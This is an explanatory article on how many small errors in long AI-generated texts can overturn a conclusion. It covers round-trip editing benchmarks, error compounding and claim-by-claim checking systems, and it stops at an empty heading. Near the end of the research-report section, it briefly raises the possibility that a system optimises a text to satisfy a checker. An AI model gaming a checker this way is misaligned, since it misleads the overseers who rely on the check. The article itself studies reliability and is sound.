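# Detecting accumulated small errors in long AI-generated texts

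## How small errors in a long text can overturn its conclusion

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can write literature reviews, legal analyses and safety assessments that contain hundreds of separate statements. Some of those statements will be wrong, as in nearly any long document written by people. Most of these errors, such as a slightly wrong percentage or a cautious finding stated a little too confidently, do little harm on their own. But a long text usually leads to a recommendation or a decision, and the errors together can make it wrong. Whoever has to accept or reject the text then faces a difficult choice, because no single line gives a good reason to reject it.

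Here, a *claim* is a single statement in a text that a reader can judge right or wrong on its own. A *small error* is one that would not on its own change what a reader should conclude or do. *Accumulated error* is the combined effect of many small errors on a text's conclusion or use.

### The 300-claim report

Suppose an AI system reads 99 studies of a medical treatment and writes a review of them. For each study, the review states whether the study supports the treatment, how large an effect it found, and how good the study is, which makes 297 claims. The review also states the number of studies in favour, the average effect, and a recommendation, which brings the total to 300. The AI system counts 66 studies that support the treatment and 33 that do not, and it recommends the treatment because a majority is in favour.

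The numbers are adapted from an example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI system defends a social science claim by a majority vote of the published papers. Medical reviewers normally pool effect sizes instead of counting votes, but votes are simpler to work with. The scale is realistic enough, since *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* covers 220 meta-analyses (studies that statistically combine the results of earlier studies). When two human reviewers checked 1,075 of its data fields, 92.8% were accurate.

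A *checker* is a person, model or program that looks for errors in a text. Its *recall* is the share of the errors that it finds, and a *false alarm* is a correct claim that it reports as an error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker that reads published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes and the checker found 60% of them. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes. Human readers confirmed 263 of these, so the other 53 were false alarms. If the 300-claim report had ten errors and this checker found six, four would remain undetected.

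### Why "at least one error" is a poor test

Suppose a text makes 300 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one error is about 95%.

A 95% chance of at least one error sounds worse than it is. The expected number of errors is three, and even if all three were verdicts wrongly counted in favour of the treatment, 63 studies would still support it. The probability would also be the same whether the typical error was a misprinted quality grade or a reversed verdict. It rises towards 100% as a text gets longer, so it will be high for any sufficiently long text, even a good one.

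Reviews written by people also often contain errors that do not change their conclusions. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked 201 systematic reviews of treatment side effects against their original sources. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the 10,386 trials, and 85.1% of the reviews had at least one meta-analysis with an extraction error. When they re-ran 288 of the faulty meta-analyses with corrected data, the direction of the effect changed in 10 (3.5%) and statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%). This sample left out cases where the correct number was unclear, so the true impact of the errors may be somewhat larger.

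Other replications mostly agree. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated ten reviews of health interventions. After they corrected their own mistakes, five of the ten meta-analyses still differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or its margin of error, but none differed in direction or significance. An older study by Jones and colleagues, summarised in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found that every data-handling error changed a summary result but none changed a review's conclusions. But Ford and colleagues, whom Hamilton and colleagues cite, redid 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that missed trials, wrongly included trials and extraction errors had reversed the statistical significance of four.

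The number of errors in a text is a bad guide to the harm they do, because much depends on the *aggregation rule*, the way a conclusion depends on its supporting claims.

### Chains, averages and majorities

In a chain, the conclusion holds only if every step holds. If each step is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, a 20-step chain holds with probability 0.99^20, about 82%, and a 100-step chain with probability 0.99^100, about 37%. The 300-claim report contains short chains rather than one long one. To get one effect size right, the AI system has to pick the right table, outcome, group of patients and unit.

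The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this calculation to language models in 2023. If each token (a word or piece of a word) goes wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens comes out right with probability (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is exact only when the errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that the same calculation also means small gains in reliability allow much longer chains of steps. The length of chain that a system completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the reliability of each step. This is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and about 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the chain ten times as long.

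Real systems break these assumptions because their accuracy varies from step to step and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzle-like tasks, found that errors cluster at a few hard steps. A chain of 100 steps with an average reliability of 99% has one failed step per attempt on average. If one hard step always fails and the other 99 never do, the chain never succeeds. If instead all 100 steps fail together in one attempt out of a hundred and none fail in the rest, the average reliability is the same but the chain succeeds 99% of the time. The 37% success rate is for steps that fail independently and equally often.

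Averages are less sensitive to small errors, provided the errors point in different directions. Suppose the AI system overstates each of the 99 effect sizes by 3%. The average is then 3% too high, and would be even with 9,900 studies. Now suppose the errors have the same typical size but are randomly too high or too low. If the effects are of similar size, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 3%/√99, or 0.3%.

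Errors can also fall between these two cases. If they have standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, the error left in an average of n figures has standard deviation σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). For 99 figures and σ = 3%, this is 0.3% with no correlation and 1.0% with a correlation of just 0.1. Adding more studies would then hardly help, since the standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ, about 0.95%. A 3% overstatement would rarely change the conclusion that a treatment works, but it could change the conclusion that the treatment works well enough to justify its price.

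A majority vote is even less sensitive to small errors. If 10% of the 99 verdicts are wrong at random, about 59 of the 66 studies that the AI system counted in favour really are in favour, and so are about 3 of the 33 that it counted against. That makes about 63 studies in favour, and a majority needs only 50. The chance that random errors at this rate would reverse the result is well under one in ten thousand.

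A report that makes 300 claims, including verdicts on 99 studies, might recommend a treatment because it counts 66 of those studies as supporting it. If 17 of the 66 verdicts are wrong, only 49 studies support the treatment. That is less than half, so the recommendation is wrong, even though the errors affect fewer than 6% of the report's claims. If the 17 errors were instead scattered at random over all 99 verdicts, about 60 studies would still support the treatment. Li and colleagues note that, in general, when two-thirds of the papers allegedly support a claim that in truth lacks a majority, at least one-sixth of all the verdicts must be false. For 99 verdicts, that means at least 17.

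Whether errors reverse the recommendation here depends largely on the margin. If the AI system had counted 50 supporters out of 99, a single wrong verdict would reverse it, and random errors at a rate of 10% would do so about 45% of the time. *Sensitivity* is how easily a few wrong claims can change a conclusion. Li and colleagues give a formal measure of it alongside their rules for debate.

There is good evidence that a conclusion's sensitivity to small errors matters in practice. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as deciding which political position a passage takes, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models in the study, the conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close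 the result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the error rate approached 70% near that threshold. The models' labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variance. A checker who knows that 95% of a text's claims are accurate therefore still needs to know how close the conclusion was to being reversed.

### Errors that do not cancel

*Systematic errors* lean the same way or share a cause, so they do not cancel out. Ten systematic errors are more worrying for the recommendation in the 300-claim report than ten scattered ones. Whether errors share a direction or a cause generally matters more than how many there are.

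AI summaries of research seem to overgeneralise findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for shifts such as turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. The odds of such a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they differed considerably. Summaries by Claude models, for example, were not significantly broader than the originals. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points to a possible cause, as language models in that study rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either laypeople or experts did.

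A study might find that a treatment benefits patients under 60 after twelve weeks, but find no benefit otherwise. If the AI system records that the study "supports the treatment", a busy reader would let the omission pass as a matter of nuance, but 17 such verdicts are enough to change the recommendation.

The human extraction errors that Xu and colleagues studied were more balanced. Correcting them lowered the effect in 52.4% of the meta-analyses and raised it in 47.6%, which may partly explain why so few conclusions changed. The large errors were less balanced, since correction raised the effect in 26 of the 37 cases where it changed by at least 20%. Xu and colleagues also studied errors in copying numbers, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of conclusions, so the two studies do not show that people's errors are generally less one-sided than those of AI systems.

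Errors can also share a cause when a model has no general tendency to exaggerate. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) put 59 questions to five models about passages that had been officially corrected. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. All five models gave the uncorrected version on three questions. One of these was about a European Union rule on testing plastics that touch food. The models answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original printing, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. If several claims in a long text rely on the uncorrected rule, they will all be wrong.

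Asking a second model to check a text is less effective when the two models' errors have shared causes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions with three possible wrong answers. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had guessed. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that both erred agreed 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

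Different models' errors do not always overlap. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about cancer research papers, and the false statements of the two smaller models never coincided, though they made very few.

### Grave errors and misleading selections

Unlike a single grave error, one of many small errors does not change the conclusion by itself. If the AI system had counted 46 supporters and typed 66, correcting that number would change the recommendation. Correcting one of the 17 leaning verdicts only lowers the count to 65, so the recommendation stands and the reader may well feel reassured.

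The same error can matter much more in one text than in another. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with two deaths in the treated group and one in an equally large control group. Misreading the two deaths as one lowers the relative risk from two to one, and the apparent danger disappears. In a review with thousands of deaths, miscounting by one would make no noticeable difference.

A text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the AI system had found 139 studies and left out 40, all of them unfavourable. The text could correctly report that 66 of the remaining 99 studies support the treatment, although 66 is fewer than half of the 139 it found. Checking each of the 300 claims would reveal no errors. AI systems do regularly omit information. In the study of cancer papers, the two larger models stated nothing false in 75 answers each, but one of them, Gemini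 2.5 Pro, had 68 omissions, and the models tended to leave out the same information.

A report's conclusion can be wrong even if the report leaves nothing out. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. The risk looks low to a reader who treats the papers as independent, but it is much higher if all ten rely on the same unproven assumption about how AI systems behave. Each paper may still be correct within its stated uncertainty. The 300-claim report could have the same fault. If 20 of the 66 favourable studies measured recovery with the same defective questionnaire, the AI system could describe every study accurately, but only 46 sound studies would support the treatment.

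## How errors build up in what current AI systems write

Measuring how errors build up in a long text is hard because someone has to know what the text should have said. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem by having a model edit a document and then undo the edit. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference from the original is damage.

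The DELEGATE-52 benchmark (a standard set of tests) has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model does not need.

### The round-trip method

In one environment, the document is a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger. A test on it could run like this:

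1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model merges these files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives it a score between 0 and 100.
4. The model starts on another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. It works on the ledger from step 2, including any errors in it.

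Each pair of edits is a round trip. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and every score compares the current document with the original.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. A model loses no points for changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg, but it does for changing it to 800 g. General-purpose comparisons worked much worse. When the researchers asked GPT 5.4 to rate how similar two versions were, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the scores on the harder cases.

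All 19 models in the study damaged the documents. By the end, the documents had lost half of their content on average, and about a quarter with the three best models. The table gives the scores of these three models and two others. The last column shows the final score each model would have had if every round trip had done as much proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the initial rate |
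|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

Early scores do not always predict late ones, so trying two models on a single edit may not show which will do better over many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip, but Kimi K2.5 finished nearly 16 points ahead.

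All five models finished above the figure in the last column, so the damage slowed down. This is probably partly because the risk varies between documents. Most models handled Python code almost without loss, for example, and an average over easy and hard documents falls more slowly than a constant rate of loss would suggest. It is probably also because most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten repetitions of the same round trip, compared with 66.9 after a mixture of tasks. The damage still continued, and GPT 5.4's score was below 60 after 100 interactions.

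Final scores were lower for longer documents. In a test of GPT 5.4 on documents from five fields, the score was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. At 30 tokens per claim, the 300-claim report would have about 9,000 tokens, near the top of this range. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8.

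### Many small errors or a few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but in individual runs a model often returns the document almost perfectly for several round trips and then loses 10 to 30 points in one. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for 81% of the total loss for GPT 5.4, 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 97% for the weakest model. The researchers therefore reject the idea that the models fail through "death by a thousand cuts", with each edit doing a little damage.

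This is strong evidence that small errors are not the main problem in this setting. Over a whole run, the smaller losses added up to only about 3 to 8 points for each of the 19 models, and stronger models had no clear advantage on them. Stronger models did better overall mostly because they had fewer critical failures. At least one critical failure occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 55% of GPT 5.4's and 96% of GPT 4o's.

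A critical failure in a round trip can also consist of many small errors. Suppose a model converts a ledger to euros and back at two slightly different exchange rates. Every amount is a little wrong, and the score could fall by more than 10 points even though no single line would alarm a reader. Losing a whole page could lower the score just as much, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which happened.

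The smaller losses can matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 3 points, Claude Opus 4.6 about 4 and GPT 5.4 about 6. Points on this scale are not the same as claims, but if 3% to 6% of the claims in the 300-claim report were wrong, that would be 9 to 18 claims, and 17 leaning verdicts would be enough to reverse the recommendation.

DELEGATE-52 does not record whether errors tend to go in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It compared human and AI revisions of essays that people wrote in 2021, using a numerical representation of each essay's meaning to measure how far, and in which direction, a revision moved it. The AI revisions moved the essays further than the human revisions did and mostly in the same direction, while the human revisions varied more in direction. The AI revisions changed the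 meaning significantly even when the instructions were to edit only the grammar. A change in meaning is not always an error, but a distortion that a model repeated in its summaries of all 99 studies would be a systematic error.

Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for the Claude models. The rest was content that was still present but wrong. A reader may notice that a document has become shorter, but wrong content can be harder to spot because an altered figure looks just like a correct one.

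### What the editing results imply for new texts

An AI system that writes the 300-claim report can read a study, record a verdict once, and go back to the study if in doubt, rather than sending each verdict through 20 edits. The 25% loss in DELEGATE-52 is therefore not an estimate of how many claims in a new text would be wrong.

The method also works only for edits that a model can reverse, and it cannot show which half of a round trip caused an error. It can make a model look better than it is, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. An AI judge checked a sample of over 12,000 editing steps and found that in about one in six, the models had carried out only part of the instruction.

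The experiment also leaves out much of what people do to catch errors. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gives no figures. In the experiment itself, four GPT models did about 6 points worse on average when they had tools to read and write files and run code, and GPT 5.4 did about 3 points worse. But this was a basic set-up, and the better models made more use of code, so a system designed for the task might do considerably better.

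The models in the study date from early 2026 or before. Final scores had risen quickly by then, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which was released 16 months later. Newer models probably lose less, but that trend is not a safe basis for estimating how much less.

The results are most relevant to systems that produce a text in stages. Many AI research tools are *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as web search. One component may search for sources, another summarise them, and a third turn the summaries into a report. An error in a summary can pass into the report, much as an error in the ledger passes into the next round trip.

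*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false statements through a pipeline with four such stages. A false statement starts as a bare fact that a checker can look up and ends as part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the false statements fell by 21.1 percentage points along the way, and 23.7% of them were never detected. Checking between stages with the same tools, instead of only at the end, reduced the share that survived by 42.2 percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one would presumably detect more, but the advantage of checking early may well remain. In the 300-claim report, comparing a verdict with its study is much easier than working out from the recommendation that the verdict was wrong.

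### Whether errors lead to more errors

If making one error makes a model more likely to make another, a long text will average more errors per page than its first page contains.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests this with a simple task. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

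The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less often a model got the hundredth step right. A step counted as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline did not come only from carrying old mistakes forward. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely next words tends to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

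Very large models performed well after a long history with no errors, but did worse when the history contained many errors. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging because many current models reason this way, but the result comes from one family of models and one artificial task.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Models given wrong answers earlier in a conversation often repeated them and became more confident. The wrong answers were chosen at random, so a model could adopt an answer without already finding it plausible.

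Both studies inserted the errors deliberately. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that experiments of the first kind cannot separate the record of a mistake from its consequences, because they have no outside environment. The distinction matters when an agent writes a text over many steps, because deleting a wrong verdict from its conversation does not remove it from a saved draft.

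Agents also correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered from 56.8% of later ones. The figure was 76.0% when the second error was of the same type as the first and 47.5% when it was not. Recovery is probably rarer when an agent is writing a review, because a failed command usually gives some sign that something has gone wrong, while a study wrongly recorded as favourable does not.

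In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), models were also more accurate near the start of ordinary long answers than later on. Accuracy fell with length even among answers that had been equally accurate up to that point, so earlier errors cannot fully explain the decline.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the smallest model was 1.28 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. This ratio rose to 2.85 for the largest model. Part of the effect must come from the subject, because a model that lacks information about where someone was born may also lack information about where they went to school. When the researchers kept only answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71. This control is fairly rough, so the true effect of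 one error on the next could be smaller still. A higher ratio also doesn't mean that larger models make more errors, because the ratio rises if a model makes fewer errors after supported claims.

Clustering on this scale would make little difference to the 300-claim report. If each of the 99 verdicts has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is about ten, with a standard deviation of 3.0 if errors are independent. If an error is 1.71 times as likely after a wrong verdict as after a right one, and the overall rate stays at 10%, the standard deviation is 3.2. At a ratio of 2.85, it is 3.5.

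Errors can also spread from a model's reasoning to its answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the individual steps of a model's reasoning and had GPT-5 remove or tone down anything in the final answer that came from unreliable steps. The average factuality score in a sample of 1,000 answers rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, so at least some of the errors were already present in the reasoning.

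### Error rates in AI research reports

The most useful figures for the 300-claim report would come from similar texts. The closest that researchers have studied are the long, cited reports that "deep research" agents write after searching the web. Researchers usually get error rates by splitting a report into separate statements and having a model check each one against sources.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) compares nine such systems. In eight of them, the share of statements that the AI checker judged right ranged from 59% for Perplexity's system to 77% for Google's, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's reports had an average of 87 checked statements, of which the checker judged about 67 right. The other 20 fall into two groups, only one of which the checker judged wrong, so it found at most about 20 wrong statements per report on average. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may be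 more accurate.

The two ends of the plausible range of error rates could lead to different conclusions about the recommendation. In the AI-assisted review of eating disorder studies, 7.2% of the checked data fields were inaccurate. At that rate, about seven of the 99 verdicts would be wrong, and the recommendation would stand even if all seven wrongly favoured the treatment. At 23%, about 23 would be wrong, more than enough to overturn the recommendation if most of them favoured the treatment. The 7.2% figure is probably the better guide, because extracting data from a known set of studies is easier than answering an open question from the web.

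The error rate also depends on the step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced unfaithful statements and citation mistakes to individual components of three research systems. Components that summarised a single document did best. One system, Nvidia's AI-Q, also summarised all the documents returned by a search together, and 62.0% of the sampled output from this step contained mistakes. Most claims in the 300-claim report concern one study, so they are the easier kind. But the average effect and the recommendation, which a reader is most likely to act on, draw on all 99 studies.

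Some errors make claims harder to check without making them false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured how often AI systems cite invented web addresses. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight ordinary models with web search. Gemini's agent cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two. A claim with an invented source may still be true, but a reader faced with 15 such sources would have to redo much of the research to find out.

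Other errors are easy to overlook because they are almost right. *DeepFact* (2026) gives an example from a report about AI research agents. The report lists several sets of test questions as "multi-hop", meaning that each question requires several facts, but most questions in one of the sets, Natural Questions, require only one. A human checker marked the statement as wrong, while an AI checker accepted it. The mistake hardly matters in a list of examples, but it could matter in a report that compares how well agents combine facts.

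All these studies measure errors in texts, but none tracks the decisions people made because of those texts, so they cannot show how often small errors add up to real harm. They also mostly cover accidental errors, which may be easier to find than errors in a text that a system has optimised to satisfy a checker.

More recent models still make errors in long texts. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna to write stories of about 10,000 words in one go, and an AI judge found about eight contradictions per 10,000 words. This count includes only contradictions within a story, because stories have no sources to check against. Wan and Chen also built a system that keeps a structured record of characters and events as it writes. They report that its consistency did not noticeably worsen between 10,000 and 100,000 words. Errors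 therefore need not become more frequent as a text gets longer, although a text ten times as long would still contain about ten times as many.

To measure this, Wan and Chen had to change how the judge worked. When it read a whole story at once, it missed more of the contradictions in longer stories. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by about 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing had not improved. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge look for errors only in the last 10,000 words or so, with the rest of the story as evidence.

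## Checking a long text claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking looks for errors in one part of a text at a time, as Wan and Chen's judge did, but uses much smaller parts. The checker compares each claim with evidence and gives a verdict before moving on to the next.

Claim-by-claim checking goes back to two systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024). FActScore splits a text into short factual statements and measures the share that a reliable source supports. SAFE also splits the text, but it searches the web for evidence. Later checkers mostly keep the same five stages: they split the text into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, fetch evidence, give a verdict on each claim, and combine the verdicts.

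### The five stages

A sentence in the 300-claim report might state that study 41 was a well-run trial and found that the treatment cut relapses by 30% in patients under 60. If the checker gives one verdict on the whole sentence, it can miss a wrong percentage because the rest is right. Splitting the sentence into separate claims makes this less likely and shows a reader which part to correct. But a model that splits the sentence might write "the treatment cuts relapses by 30%", which drops the age limit, and the checker would then judge a claim the text never made.

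*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims that several systems extracted with claims that people had marked in the same texts. Its score, from 0 to 100, falls when a system misses a marked claim or produces extra claims. SAFE scored 57 and FActScore 31, and the cases the researchers inspected suggested that most older systems split texts too finely. Because the score depends on similar wording, a system can lose points for a correct claim that the annotators phrased differently.

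Many claims are unclear outside their paragraph. Before searching for evidence on "It had no effect after six months," the checker has to replace "it" with the name of the treatment and add which study the sentence is about. If these added details are wrong, the checker may reject a claim that was true in the original text.

The obvious evidence to check the 300-claim report against is the 99 studies. For a text on an open question, the checker has to search for evidence, and more search results do not necessarily improve its verdicts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini. When the model read ten search snippets per sentence, it rejected only 16% of the unsupported sentences. The figure fell to 11% with twenty snippets and to 9% with passages from full web pages, perhaps because irrelevant passages interfered. A second, narrower search about whatever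 the first one had left open raised the figure to 52%, but false alarms also rose, from about 5% to 11%.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) checks claims without outside evidence. It turns each claim into up to three short questions, asks the same model to answer them in a new session without the original text, and measures how far the answers contradict the claim. In one example, a model got a person's profession wrong and invented a whole biography to fit. Several versions of the biography agreed with one another, but when the researchers asked only about the profession, the model's answers were inconsistent. The method can expose invented details when no source is available, but it cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time, such as the uncorrected European Union rule that all five models gave in the study of official corrections.

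Some checkers label each claim only as supported or unsupported. Others distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it does not settle. This helps readers because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unsettled one may only need a better source.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to report the share of claims that the evidence supports, as FActScore does. This share is useful for comparing texts, but correcting a text requires the list of failed claims. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) uses a more elaborate method that can handle sources that disagree. It starts by giving each claim a 50% chance of being true and each passage from a reliable source a 99% chance. A model then estimates how likely each passage is to support or contradict each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The system uses these estimates to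 calculate a new probability for every claim and labels those below 50% as false.

The system passes the failed claims and the evidence to a model that rewrites the text. It repeats this until the share of supported claims is high enough or stops rising. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report large improvements, but they measured them with the same assessment method that guides the corrections, so part of the gain may come from fitting the text to that method rather than making it more accurate.

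### Spending less effort on easy claims

SAFE makes up to 13 calls per claim: two to prepare the claim, five to write search queries, five to run the searches, and one to reach a verdict. The 300-claim report could therefore require up to 3,900 calls. Newer systems try to reduce this work when a claim is easy to check or several claims need the same evidence.

ElementCheck splits only complex sentences. It lists the people, places and other things a sentence mentions, and links any two that the sentence connects with a checkable fact. If the links form a single network in which no two items are more than three links apart, ElementCheck judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, rejecting the sentence if the evidence contradicts any link and accepting it if the evidence supports every link. If some links remain unsettled, it writes a narrower claim about them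 and searches again. The model's input includes the full sentence throughout, so words such as "not" or "under 60" do not get lost.

On AI-written answers averaging 465 words, ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini made 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 125 calls and 94 searches for SAFE. Across three test sets, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 64.8%, compared with 53.5% for SAFE and 50% for guessing. But ElementCheck gave a verdict on only 81% of the sentences, compared with 96% for SAFE.

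Which sentences are split may matter less than the design suggests. In a simplified test, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 37% of the sentences for detailed checking. Choosing them at random was less than one percentage point worse than using the network of links, at least when the checker had only two verdicts available. Much of the saving probably comes from checking fewer sentences in detail, whichever ones they are.

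EAVer groups claims about the same person, place or other subject. The model rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it rates every claim in a group high, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the whole group and keeps a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims. Zheng and colleagues used 1,447 worked examples to train small models to do this. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the examples from texts with known answers.

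The table compares EAVer, which uses the small model Qwen3-8B, with older systems and with Claude Opus 4.8 without search. VeriFastScore, from 2025, searches once per sentence and uses one trained model to both extract and judge the claims. The first test set resembles EAVer's training data, while the second comes from a different source and has human annotations.

| Checker | Searches per text | Unsupported claims accepted, first test set | Unsupported claims accepted, second test set |
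|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 69% | 42% |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The true share they missed is probably higher, because the comparison leaves out claims that a system lost or garbled when splitting the text.

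EAVer's rule for skipping searches did not seem to make it less accurate. Without the rule, it searched almost twice as often and did slightly worse. However, its confidence ratings did not reliably indicate its accuracy. Its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often look familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 can bring up pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

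In the 300-claim report, the three claims about each study need the same evidence, so a checker could group them and open each study once, making 99 lookups instead of 297.

### Thirty errors in the 300-claim report

Suppose 30 of the 300 claims are wrong, and a checker finds 60% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct claims. EAVer's recall is close to 60%, and the checker in *To Err Is Human* found 60% of the planted mistakes. In this example, the checker would find about 18 of the 30 errors and miss 12. It would also flag 13 or 14 of the 270 correct claims, so the reader would get a list of about 32 claims, only a little over half of them wrong.

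If a person checks all 32 flagged claims against the studies and corrects the wrong ones, 12 of the original 30 errors remain. If a model instead rewrites every flagged claim and introduces errors into the correct ones, the text still has about 26 errors. A careful model with the right evidence would leave many of the correct claims alone, but automatic correction is riskier when false alarms are common.

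Twelve missed errors can also leave a wrong recommendation in place. If 20 of the 30 errors are studies wrongly counted as favourable, only 46 of the 99 studies really support the treatment. The checker finds about 12 of those 20, which lowers the count from 66 to 54. That is still a majority, so the corrected text continues to recommend the treatment.

A checker that finds more errors may also raise more false alarms. When ElementCheck switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1, the share of unsupported sentences it rejected rose from 56% to 80%, and the share of supported sentences it rejected rose from 13% to 33%. At the GPT-5.1 rates, a checker would find 24 of the 30 errors in the 300-claim report but would also flag 89 correct claims, so a reader would have to recheck more than a third of the claims. A checker that has the 99 studies should do better than one that depends on web searches,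 since a true claim can look unsupported when the search misses the right page.

### Finding the first wrong step

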